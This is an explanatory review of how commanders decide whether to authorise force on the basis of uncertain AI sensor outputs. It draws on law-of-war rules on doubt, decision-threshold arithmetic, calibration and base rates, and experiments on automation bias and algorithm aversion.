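# Human willingness to authorise AI-enabled weapons when sensor information is uncertain

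## What is a person asked to decide when an AI system's reading is uncertain?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret sensor data. The software finds vehicles in drone footage, matches intercepted signals to suspected units and proposes targets. Its outputs are only probable, and a person usually has to decide whether to authorise force based on them. Authorisation is a person's decision to permit force, either against one target or by activating a weapon that will choose targets within set limits.

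A person who approves a false warning may kill someone who posed no threat, and a person who refuses a correct one may leave soldiers or civilians open to attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) argues that rejecting sound outputs can do just as much harm as trusting machines too much, although debate has focused more on the danger of too much trust.

Computers have played a part in such decisions for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of air defence, where software helps crews detect objects in the sky. Older software of this kind follows rules that programmers wrote and always produces the same output from the same input. Machine-learning systems instead extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and people often struggle to trace how an input led to an output.

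### From sensor signal to authorisation

In an invented case, a supply convoy has stopped at a damaged bridge near dusk. A small drone overhead carries a daylight camera and an infrared camera, and an escort vehicle carries a radar. A pickup truck leaves a farm track a kilometre and a half away and drives towards the convoy at about 50 km/h. A red box appears around the truck on the captain's tablet, with the label "armed vehicle", a score of 80% and a recommendation to engage. She has less than two minutes to decide whether to authorise an attack.

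The process that produces that red box starts with light, heat and radar echoes. Every sensor adds noise, or random variation unrelated to the scene, and a camera adds more in poor light. A tarpaulin over the truck's bed hides the feature that matters most. A sharper image would not reveal it, and no sensor records what the driver intends.

Detection comes next, when the software separates an object from its background. It can miss a real object or detect one that is not there. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) lists missed detections and possible false detections among the four general ways self-driving cars crash. Engineers can reduce either fault by accepting more of the other. For example, a more sensitive setting detects more trucks but also marks more shadows as objects.

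The software then classifies the object by comparing it with patterns from its training data. A classifier that does well in trials can still do badly in the field if conditions there are different. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) give the example that a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Similarly, if developers trained the captain's software on pickups in the desert at noon, it might not work on a wet farm road at dusk. Operators can sometimes see that performance has dropped, but not always. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a 2020 sales demonstration of an algorithm that supposedly distinguished military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, it marked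 a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Anyone watching could spot that mistake, but it is much harder to notice when an infrared system labels a cluster of hot radiators as people, particularly if the error never came up in testing.

Holland Michel (2021) writes in *Known Unknowns*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that such systems need data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data from their development. War makes all of these harder to achieve, partly because the enemy deliberately interferes. According to Popular Science, researchers got an object-recognition algorithm to classify an apple as an iPod by sticking a paper label on it. On the convoy's road, a mortar crew might pile hay over the tube, or someone might lash a drainpipe to a decoy to draw fire. Concealment also makes these systems harder to train. Probasco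 and colleagues point out that armed forces hide their rarest and most valuable equipment, which leaves developers with few examples to train on.

Suppose the sensors conflict. The camera image shows a long, straight edge under the tarpaulin. The infrared image shows two warm shapes beside it, which could be fighters or sheep. The software also has a forty-minute-old report of a mortar crew in a similar pickup ten kilometres away, though that crew may have changed vehicles since. The software combines all this into one percentage. The tablet shows the same 80% whether it comes from several mildly suspicious readings or from one alarming reading and several reassuring ones. If the same software produced the old report, treating that report as separate evidence could count the same mistake twice.

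The meaning of a confidence score depends on whether it is calibrated, so that outputs scored 80% are correct about 80% of the time. Calibration can fail when conditions change. A calibrated score is also easy to confuse with a detection rate, which is the share of real cases the system finds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) shows the difference with breast-cancer screening. A mammogram finds 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of the women screened have cancer, so only about 7% of those who test positive have it.

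The same arithmetic applies to trucks. Let *s* be the share of armed vehicles that trigger an alarm, *c* the share of harmless vehicles that the software correctly clears, and *b* the base rate, meaning the share of all vehicles on the road that are armed. Then

P(armed, given an alarm) = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)].

If a system flags 80% of armed vehicles and correctly clears 90% of unarmed ones, its alarms are right about 7% of the time on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is armed. On a road where one in five is armed, they are right 67% of the time. People, including physicians, tend to give too little weight to the base rate, which here is the share of vehicles that are armed. Psychologists call this base rate neglect.

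Wording can make the number easier or harder to question. Probasco and colleagues contrast a flat prediction, such as a 90% chance of an uprising, with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases where certain indicators were present. The captain's tablet might use the second style and display "in daylight trials, 80% of vehicles with this profile were armed". She could then ask whether those trials apply to a truck seen at dusk.

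A recommendation includes a judgement that no sensor supplied. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort decision-support software by whether it describes, predicts or prescribes, and many systems do more than one. The red box describes what the system detected, while the word "engage" prescribes an action. Somebody, perhaps a developer or a headquarters, chose the score at which the system starts to prescribe, and that choice depends on which mistakes they considered worse.

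The captain therefore must decide more than whether the label is right. An armed pickup might belong to the local police. The law of war requires her to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. She also has options that the tablet may not list, such as a warning shot, a call to the police post or another pass by the drone. In larger operations, different people identify, track, vet and approve a target, often using several linked systems, and an early mistake can reach the last person as fact. Holland Michel gave Popular Science the example of a drone that wrongly rates an area as almost empty of civilians. Soldiers acting on that rating would not necessarily know it was wrong, and might have no time to check.

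### Approving a target and approving an activation

The captain's tablet is an AI decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), states that such tools do not "make" decisions, though they often influence them a great deal. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* explains that the weapon strikes when sensor data fit a generalised "target profile". The user does not choose or even know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike (ICRC, 2026).

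*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of system by how an error leads to harm. If a decision-support system mislabels a farmer's truck, harm follows only if a person believes the label and acts on it. An autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake attacks unless something stops it. The person using the weapon has already made a judgement, in general terms, and that judgement can go out of date while the weapon is still operating.

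Suppose the captain instead has an armed drone that will circle for an hour and attack any pickup with a mounted weapon inside a two-kilometre square. There may be no truck in sight when she decides whether to authorise it, so she needs to know what will drive into the square within the hour. If the drone wrongly attacks 1% of the harmless vehicles it meets, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack among *n* harmless vehicles is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 2% for two vehicles on a closed road and 26% for thirty on a market day. Independence is a generous assumption, because if local farmers' trucks carry a sprayer that resembles a gun, the drone may attack one truck after another. It would also fail to attack an armed truck that does not fit its target profile.

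"Willingness to authorise" therefore means different things for the two kinds of system. With decision support, it is a readiness to accept a claim about a particular vehicle, and the captain can say yes to one truck and no to the next. With an autonomous weapon, it is a readiness to accept a range of possible encounters, within limits of place, time and target type that she can tighten before activation but may be unable to change afterwards. Rejecting one recommendation spares one vehicle, while declining to activate the drone leaves the convoy without that protection for the full hour. A commander could, without contradiction, approve many single strikes but never activate the weapon, or activate it at sea, where there are few civilians to hit, but distrust every recommendation in a town, so survey answers about one kind of system are poor evidence about the other.

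The same machine can be both a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own. Blanchard and Bruun use it to show that the category depends on configuration and command as much as on hardware. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes weapons with "last mile" autonomy. Some select a final target within limits that people have already set, while others take over only if jamming cuts the link to the operator. A decision-support system can also become an autonomous weapon in effect, with no new technology, if its operator approves every recommendation without examining it.

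### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists divide what people usually call uncertainty into risk, where a person knows the probabilities, and ambiguity, where they don't. For example, someone drawing a ball from a bag faces risk if they know it holds fifty red and fifty black balls, but ambiguity if they don't know the mixture, even if their best guess is also fifty-fifty.

Knowing the odds does not remove uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin. Repeated tosses can establish that heads comes up half the time, but they cannot show how the next toss will land. The captain is in the same position when the tablet displays a calibrated 80% in the conditions where testers established that figure. She knows there is a one-in-five chance of error and can weigh it. At dusk, on a road unlike anything in the trials, the tablet still displays 80%, but the true figure might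 be 90% or 50%. She has no good way to tell, so the case is ambiguous. Activating an autonomous weapon usually adds to the ambiguity, because nobody knows how many vehicles will arrive later.

### Following the machine and rejecting it

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting errors into two types. In an error of commission, a person acts on incorrect guidance, as when the captain fires on a farmer because the box was red. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a sentry sees a truck speed up towards the convoy but does nothing because the tablet is blank. Automation bias can lead to too little force as well as too much. Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting a machine's output or preferring a human source when the machine's accuracy does not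 justify doing so.

Each decision falls into one of four cases. Their labels come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of how people use AI advice. The table adds what each case would mean on the convoy's road, counting a blank screen as advice that there is no threat.

| Advice | Response | Outcome | The system warned of an armed truck | The system indicated no threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
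| Correct | Follow | Correct adherence | Captain stops an attacker | Captain lets a farmer pass |
| Correct | Reject | Detrimental override | Captain holds fire and the convoy is hit | Captain fires on a farmer |
| Incorrect | Follow | Detrimental adherence | Captain fires on a farmer | Captain lets an attacker through |
| Incorrect | Reject | Corrective override | Captain holds fire and spares a farmer | Captain stops an attacker |

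*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. It also separates reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. The captain may distrust her tablet and follow it anyway because she has nothing better.

One bad outcome does not establish a bias. If the 80% score is sound and the captain has no other information, she will still be wrong one time in five when she follows the advice. Von Felten and colleagues explain that researchers also cannot infer reliance when a person's first judgement matches the advice, since a captain may have decided that the truck was hostile before she saw the red box. Researchers therefore record one judgement before the advice appears and another after it. They then measure how often people switch when they were wrong and the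 machine was right, and how often they keep their judgement when they were right and the machine was wrong.

Following correct warnings and rejecting false ones are separate abilities, so low automation bias does not imply high algorithm aversion. If a system gives 100 warnings and 80 are correct, an officer who follows them all accepts 20 false warnings, while one who rejects them all loses 80 good ones. A third officer who follows 76 of the correct warnings and 4 of the false ones shows little bias or aversion. Kahn and colleagues state that strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but that someone without that bias need not be averse, because they may be relying on the system as much as its accuracy warrants, which is calibrated reliance. Their claim about strong bias applies to a person's general tendency. The same officer could well trust the tablet too much in fog, where it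 performs poorly, and too little in clear daylight.

Not every refusal shows aversion to AI. If the captain would also have held fire had the report come from a human scout who was right 80% of the time, she is objecting mainly to the odds of error rather than to the machine.

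## How certain must a commander be before authorising force?

A commander who refuses to strike because the chance of error is one in five is applying a standard, even if she couldn't put it into words. The law of war provides part of that standard but doesn't set a required percentage of certainty. Decision theory can be used to calculate one, but only after someone has judged how bad each kind of mistake would be.

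### The rules on doubt

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions that most states have joined, though the United States has not. Under article 50(1), an attacker who is in doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under article 52(3), an attacker who is in doubt whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, for military action must presume that it is not. Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, meaning one they may lawfully strike.

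Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian "in case of doubt". Taken literally, this would rule out almost every attack. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject that reading because states have never fought that way. They find general agreement that an attacker may not act on speculation, but no agreement on how much more certainty is required. When the Protocol was negotiated between 1974 and 1977, Belgium and the UK proposed presuming that a person was a civilian until there were "reasonable grounds for supposing that he is about to commit a hostile act". The other delegates rejected the proposal and left "doubt" undefined.

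Some states later narrowed the rule for themselves through declarations they made when they joined, which are listed in the Dutch government's register, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The UK declared that article 50(1) applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information, and that it does not override the duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. France made the same point about troops but did not use the word "substantial". Canada and Germany declared that nobody may judge a commander's decision with hindsight.

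The declarations also differ in wording that could matter for AI. The UK, Canada and Ireland refer to information "reasonably available" to the commander, while Austria refers to information "actually available". Suppose a test report at headquarters shows that the captain's software performs badly at dusk, but nobody has sent it to her. She did not actually have the report, but a court might well find that it was reasonably available to her.

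The United States long disputed the presumption. In 1985 its Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that article 50(1) would give extra protection to guerrillas, who benefit from passing as civilians. In the first edition of its Law of War Manual, in 2015, the Pentagon denied that any such presumption existed in customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It reversed its position in July 2023. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), US commanders "must presume" that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. Being a man of military age is not enough to make someone a target. But the revised Manual sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof", and a commander who acts in good faith and takes feasible precautions may attack despite "some doubt".

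Several lawyers objected to the change. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer, argued in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) that it could endanger both soldiers and civilians. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of commentaries published at West Point, complained that the treaty rule applies only once doubt arises, whereas the Manual seems to tell soldiers to start by treating everything around them as civilian. Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, wrote in the same series that lawyers must now advise commanders to presume civilian status without being able to say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Cox is right that the Manual doesn't specify this, but the older text gave no figure either.

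A presumption determines what a commander must do when the information is insufficient. It is easy to mistake for an estimate, but it does not indicate how many of the trucks on a given road are armed.

In another Lieber Institute commentary, William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, welcomed the revision but questioned how it handles cognitive bias. The Manual treats practices that reduce such bias, and so prevent misidentification, as precautions that the law does not require. Boothby argues that if commanders know that a bias leads people to misidentify targets and that training reduces it, then the training is a feasible precaution and the law already requires it. On that argument, an army may be breaking the law, even before anyone fires, if it gives officers AI recommendations without preparing them for automation bias.

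Governments sometimes impose stricter standards as policy. US ground forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "positive identification", which their rules defined as "reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target". In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" about the target, and "near certainty" that no non-combatant would be hurt, for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Neither standard specifies a percentage. Schmitt and Schauss think the word "positive" misleads soldiers by suggesting a fixed level of certainty that the law does not set.

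Policy can also loosen without any change to the treaty. At a Pentagon briefing in March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement", as *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) reports. In *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Human Rights Watch accuses Hegseth of deliberately weakening civilian protection by removing senior military lawyers and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm.

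Lawyers assess a decision to attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information and time. This test is nearly circular, because the certainty it requires is whatever a reasonable commander would require. But official guidance lists factors that such a commander should weigh. The list in the ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, includes the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. The US Manual has a similar list. In decision theory, the threshold for attacking also depends on the harm from wrongly attacking and the harm from wrongly holding back.

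### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the truck is a lawful target, *B* the harm that a correct strike averts and *C* the harm that a mistaken strike causes. On average, a strike averts *pB* and causes (1 − *p*)*C*. The captain should therefore strike if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the decision threshold, the probability above which she should authorise force, is

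*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a mistaken strike would do as much harm as a correct one would prevent, the threshold for authorising force is 50% certainty that the strike is correct. The threshold rises to 75% if a mistaken strike would do three times as much harm as a correct one would prevent, and to 90% if it would do nine times as much. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so the commander does not need to measure them in any particular unit.

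*B* is the harm that the strike itself prevents, which may be much less than the harm an armed truck could do. If the convoy can avoid most of the danger by reversing behind a ridge, *B* shrinks and the threshold rises. *B* is large if the convoy is stuck at the bridge with wounded aboard.

Schmitt and Schauss propose nearly the same rule as a reading of the law. They compare the value of a strike's desired effect with the value of the unintended harm, each multiplied by its probability. They then break these probabilities down. A strike achieves its purpose only if the attacker has identified the target correctly, the weapon works, and the destruction has the intended effect. For example, killing an insurgent leader achieves less if a capable deputy takes over the next day.

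The chance that the weapon works does not affect the threshold when it is the same for a hostile and a harmless target, as it usually is for people, but it may differ for buildings. Suppose a building could be either a hardened bunker, which a bomb has a 50% chance of destroying, or an ordinary house, which the bomb would certainly destroy. If *B* equals *C*, the threshold rises from 50% to 67%.

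The formula's lack of a lower limit is a serious problem. If *B* is four times *C*, the threshold falls to 20%, and the captain could attack a truck with nearly an 80% chance of being harmless. Under the US Manual, she must have an "honest and genuine belief" that the truck is a military objective, and nobody can honestly believe that if they put the probability at 21%. Schmitt and Schauss do accept "a significant likelihood of misidentification" if the target is valuable enough, but they warn against applying their formulae mechanically.

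The philosopher and lawyer Adil Haque argues that, at a minimum, the evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against, and must be reliable enough to support a belief at all. Beyond that minimum, the certainty required depends on what is at stake. A soldier who sees three armed men threatening nobody should attack only if "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. If the men seem about to attack a much larger group, a "reasonable belief" is enough. In his view, killing an innocent person is also morally worse than failing to stop someone who may kill. In the formula, that amounts to multiplying *C*. If one farmer's life is at stake against one soldier's, giving the mistaken killing triple weight raises the captain's threshold from 50% to 75%.

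The lawyer Geoffrey Corn borrows a set of increasingly strict standards from US rules on police searches. "Reasonable suspicion" would be enough to attack enemy soldiers and equipment in a conventional battle. Attacks on normally civilian objects would need "probable cause", and attacks on civilians thought to be taking part in the fighting would need a preponderance of the evidence. These standards are easier to teach than a formula, but they leave out much of what varies from case to case, such as whether the convoy can hide behind a ridge.

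Haque's floor and the formula are compatible if a commander applies whichever requires more certainty. The formula can then raise the required certainty above the floor, but it can never justify attacking someone who is probably a civilian.

### What an alert is worth

The captain still has to estimate *p*, the probability that the object is hostile. Suppose 100 of 1,000 objects are hostile, and a sensor detects 90% of the hostile ones and raises a false alarm on 10% of the rest. It flags 90 hostile objects and 90 harmless ones, so an alert is right half the time, far below a 90% threshold.

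If a second sensor of equal quality examines the 180 flagged objects, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it also flags 81 of the 90 hostile objects and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. When both sensors flag an object as hostile, they are therefore right 90% of the time, which only just reaches the threshold when *C* = 9*B*. The 81 correct strikes avert 81*B* of harm and the nine mistaken ones cause 81*B* of harm, so the captain does no better by firing than by holding fire. Requiring both sensors to agree also lets 19 of the 100 hostile objects through, compared with 10 when using the first sensor alone.

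If the second sensor does not confirm the first, the probability that an object is hostile returns to the commander's initial 10%. The first sensor flags 90 objects that the second does not confirm, and 9 of them are hostile.

How much a second sensor adds to a commander's certainty depends on whether its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If the same tarpaulin fools both sensors, the second may confirm all 180 alerts, and the probability that a confirmed object is hostile stays at 50%. If the second confirms 81 of the hostile objects but repeats half of the first sensor's false alarms, the probability is 64%. Two screens showing the same warning look equally convincing in all these cases. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, suggests five questions for a legal officer to ask before an AI-recommended strike. The first is whether the unit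 can identify the target as lawful from evidence that does not depend on the AI.

The captain must weigh the same harms before activating the armed drone for an hour. Suppose she expects one armed truck in that hour, and the drone has a 90% chance of stopping it but wrongly attacks 1% of harmless vehicles. On a market day with thirty harmless vehicles, activating the drone averts an average harm of 0.9*B* and causes an average harm of 0.3*C*, so it is worthwhile only if *C* is less than three times *B*. On a closed road with two harmless vehicles, the average harm caused falls to 0.02*C*, and activation would be worthwhile even if *C* were nine times *B*.

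### Moving the alarm setting

Signal detection theory, which grew out of mid-twentieth-century radar research, distinguishes between sensitivity and the criterion, which the word "accuracy" tends to blur. Hostile objects produce higher readings on average than other objects, but the two groups' readings overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups' readings are. The criterion is the reading above which the sensor or the person treats an object as hostile. A better camera improves sensitivity, while moving the criterion only reduces missed targets by increasing false alarms, or the reverse.

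The table applies this to the same 1,000 objects. It assumes that each group's readings follow a bell curve of the same width and that the captain strikes every flagged object. The last two columns give the total harm in units of *B*, counting *B* for each hostile object missed and *C* for each harmless one struck.

| Setting | Hostile flagged (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 900) | Alerts that are right | Total harm if *C* = *B* | Total harm if *C* = 9*B* |
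|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sensitive | 99 | 366 | 21% | 367 | 3,295 |
| Middle | 90 | 90 | 50% | 100 | 820 |
| Strict | 59 | 9 | 87% | 50 | 122 |
| Very strict | 33 | 1 | 97% | 68 | 76 |
| Never strike | 0 | 0 | – | 100 | 100 |

If a mistaken strike and a missed hostile object are equally harmful, the strict setting does the least harm of these five. If a mistaken strike is nine times as harmful, the strict setting does more harm than never striking, even though 87% of its alerts are right. In that case, only the very strict setting does less harm than never striking, and it misses two-thirds of the hostile objects.

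A captain with a 90% threshold needs a setting at which 97% of alerts are right, because the threshold applies to the weakest alert the captain would act on, and most alerts are stronger. At the strict setting, for example, 87% of alerts are right, but the weakest have only a 62% chance of being right.

In general, the commander should strike if the evidence is more than (*C*/*B*) × (1 − *b*)/*b* times as likely to come from a hostile object as from a harmless one, where *b* is the base rate. With a base rate of 10% and *C* = 9*B*, this threshold is 81. One alert from the 90% sensor is nine times as likely to come from a hostile object as from a harmless one, so two independent alerts are 9 × 9 = 81 times as likely, which just reaches the threshold.

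The theory also applies to people. An officer who rejects many correct warnings may be poor at telling good warnings from bad ones, or she may tell them apart very well but have a high threshold because she dreads killing a farmer. To find out which, researchers also need to know how often she accepts false warnings. The remedies differ too, since practice at reading sensor images could reduce both errors, whereas an order to be more careful, or more aggressive, would reduce one and increase the other.

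### What more time is worth

The captain can often look again before she decides. Suppose *C* is 3*B*, so the threshold is 75%, and 100 trucks like the one she is assessing each have a calibrated score of 80%. Striking all of them averts 80*B* of harm and causes 60*B*, a net gain of 20*B*. If she instead waits for a second, independent sensor with the same 90% and 10% rates as before, and strikes only the trucks it also identifies as armed, she strikes 72 of the 80 armed trucks and 2 of the 20 harmless ones. The net gain is then 72*B* − 6*B* = 66*B*.

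Some armed trucks may open fire while the commander waits, but waiting is still the better policy as long as she loses less than about 64% of her chances to stop an armed truck. A probability above the threshold is therefore not enough to justify striking at once.

Article 57 has a similar effect because it requires attackers to check when they feasibly can. Several states define "feasible" as practically possible in all the circumstances, including military ones. The US Manual's examples include comparing the location with no-strike lists, gathering more imagery and sending a message to see how the target reacts. On the convoy's road, the captain might fire a warning shot. A farmer would probably brake, but might accelerate out of fear.

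Faster software does not always leave more time for such checks. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, consider AI that detects nuclear missile launches. Leaders have half an hour or less between launch and impact, and faster detection should leave them more of that time. But a mistaken response would be catastrophic, so people must verify each alarm, which could use up all the time gained.

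Their argument is stronger when real attacks are very rare. If an attack comes on one day in 100,000, a detector that never misses one but raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand will be right in only about 1% of its alarms.

### Why the score cannot stand in for the probability

The Cove's article describes a commander who receives a target recommendation with a score of 0.94 from a partner country's AI. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal officer. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for such a decision.

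A score of 0.94 clears a 90% threshold only if the score is calibrated for that night's conditions. Training teaches a classifier to score the correct label above the others, but this does not guarantee that the scores match how often the classifier is right. Testers have to check that separately by collecting many outputs with similar scores and counting how many were correct.

Even a calibrated score can become wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose testers calibrated the captain's software in trials where half the vehicles were armed. A score of 80% then meant odds of four to one, so the evidence behind it was four times as likely to come from an armed vehicle as from an unarmed one. On a road where one vehicle in ten is armed, the same evidence gives odds of four to nine, or a 31% chance that the vehicle is armed, but the tablet still shows 80% even if the software is working correctly.

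A confidence score that is accurate on average can also mislead in particular conditions. If outputs scored 80% are right 95% of the time in daylight and 65% of the time at dusk, and the trials included equal numbers of each, the score is calibrated overall. But a captain who requires 75% certainty and trusts the score at dusk will authorise strikes that have only a 65% chance of being right, which is below her threshold.

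The tablet also gives only the probability that the truck is armed, while *p* is the probability that it is a lawful target. If one in four armed pickups in the district belongs to the local police, and the software flags police and enemy trucks equally often, an accurate 80% probability that the truck is armed means a 60% probability that it is a lawful target.

Recalibrating in wartime is hard because feedback is uneven. Soldiers may inspect the wreck of a truck they destroyed, but they seldom find out what was in one they let pass.

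### When the probability is only a range

Even good test results go out of date. Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that capable enemies break their patterns once they realise someone is exploiting them, so new data stop resembling the data from which the software learned. The captain may then know only that *p* lies within a range. This ambiguity affects her decision only if the range straddles her threshold.

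Suppose *C* = 3*B*, so the threshold is 75%, and *p* could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. An expected-value rule uses a single best estimate of *p*. If the commander gives every value in the range equal weight, her estimate is 77.5%, which is above the threshold, so she strikes.

A worst-case rule compares the greatest expected harm from each choice and picks the choice where it is smaller. If she strikes, the worst case is that *p* is 60%, and the expected harm is 0.4 × 3*B* = 1.2*B*. If she holds fire, the worst case is that *p* is 95%, and the expected harm is 0.95*B*. She therefore holds fire, so the two rules lead to different choices with the same facts and values.

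A cautious commander can easily apply the worst-case rule only to striking. Suppose the range is 70% to 95%. If she assumes the worst about striking and treats holding fire as harmless, she will refuse to strike, because at 70% a strike is expected to do more harm than good. But holding fire can also get people killed. The worst expected harm is 0.3 × 3*B* = 0.9*B* from striking and 0.95*B* from holding fire, so striking is the better choice under a worst-case rule that counts both.

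A third rule minimises the commander's maximum regret, where regret is the difference between the outcome of her choice and the best outcome she could have had. With the original range, her maximum regret is 0.6*B* if she strikes and 0.8*B* if she holds fire, so she strikes, as she does under the expected-value rule.

No theorem shows which rule a commander ought to follow. The case for expected value is that it does the least total harm over many decisions, provided the estimates are right on average. That condition is doubtful when every convoy uses the same software, because an error in one captain's estimate would recur in the other captains' estimates. The worst-case rule guards against this, but its result depends heavily on the ends of the range, which are often the least reliable numbers. Many people dislike ambiguity for its own sake, but this psychological fact does not support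 any of the rules.

The law gives some direction, as Article 50(1) favours holding fire when a person's status is uncertain. In their declarations, Britain and France also take the danger to troops into account, so the two governments at least accept that holding fire can cause harm.

### Can the harms go on one scale?

All of this assumes that a commander can compare the death of a farmer with the loss of a convoy. At the 1970s negotiations, some delegates objected to the separate rule of proportionality because it required comparing values that have no common measure. That rule prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the delegates feared that attackers could justify almost anything by claiming a large enough advantage. Schmitt and Schauss concede that nobody can express the value of an attack mathematically, but argue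 that competent commanders generally have a sense of how important a target is and how likely an attack is to succeed.

A stronger reply is that commanders make the comparison whether or not they do the arithmetic. Rearranging the formula gives *C*/*B* = *p*\*/(1 − *p*\*). An officer who will strike at 90% but not at 80% acts as if a mistaken strike were between four and nine times as bad as the harm that a correct one averts. The "near certainty" policy implies a ratio of 19 if the phrase means 95%, and a ratio of 99 if it means 99%. Someone who finds these ratios absurd has a reason to reconsider the threshold. The ratio that an officer's choices imply may still be wrong, even if the officer applies it consistently.

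The objection is stronger against precise numbers than against comparing the harms at all. Suppose the captain is sure that killing a farmer by mistake would be between two and nine times as bad as the harm she might prevent, but cannot be more precise. Her threshold then lies somewhere between 67% and 90%. Below 67% she should hold fire, and above 90% she may strike if the law's other conditions are met. In between, the formula gives no answer, and she would struggle to work one out in less than two minutes. Her superiors could decide beforehand what she should do in that range by setting engagement criteria, the conditions that must hold before she may use a weapon.

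## Do people change their identification of a target when a machine disagrees?

To use a decision threshold, a captain needs a probability to compare with it, and sometimes she has two, her own and the software's. Suppose she has watched the truck through binoculars and judged that it belongs to a farmer before the software's red box appears. She must then decide how much weight to give each estimate. Several experiments put people in roughly this position by asking them to identify a target, giving them advice that may contradict their answer, and then asking them again.

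### Earlier work on combat identification

Friendly fire prompted much of the early research. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed Cameron University students slides of Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and an automated aid helped them decide which slides contained a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they were told why it might err. This explanation made them rely on the aid more, even when its accuracy did not warrant it.

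*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) simulated a device on a soldier's rifle that sends a query to transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets. A reply means that the target is a friend, but no reply could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. The researchers varied the device's reliability and told only half the participants what it was. Those participants adjusted their criterion for treating a target as hostile more appropriately than those who had to guess the reliability.

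In both experiments, at least some participants had a way to learn how good the aid was. Later researchers took that information away.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people advice that was unrelated to the truth. In their first experiment, 135 participants, mostly undergraduates, sat facing either a life-size humanoid robot or an animated version of it on a screen. Each participant flew a simulated drone over twelve destinations, some occupied by violent enemies and others by civilian allies.

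At each destination, the participant saw eight grey aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered and rated their confidence again. After another comment from the robot, they chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

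The robot disagreed half the time, whether or not the participant was right. It had told participants beforehand that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Participants did not find out during the task whether an answer was correct.

To get participants to take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that enemies left alive would go on to harm civilians, which meant that never firing would not protect the innocent. This framing raises *B*, the harm that a correct strike averts, and so lowers the threshold for firing.

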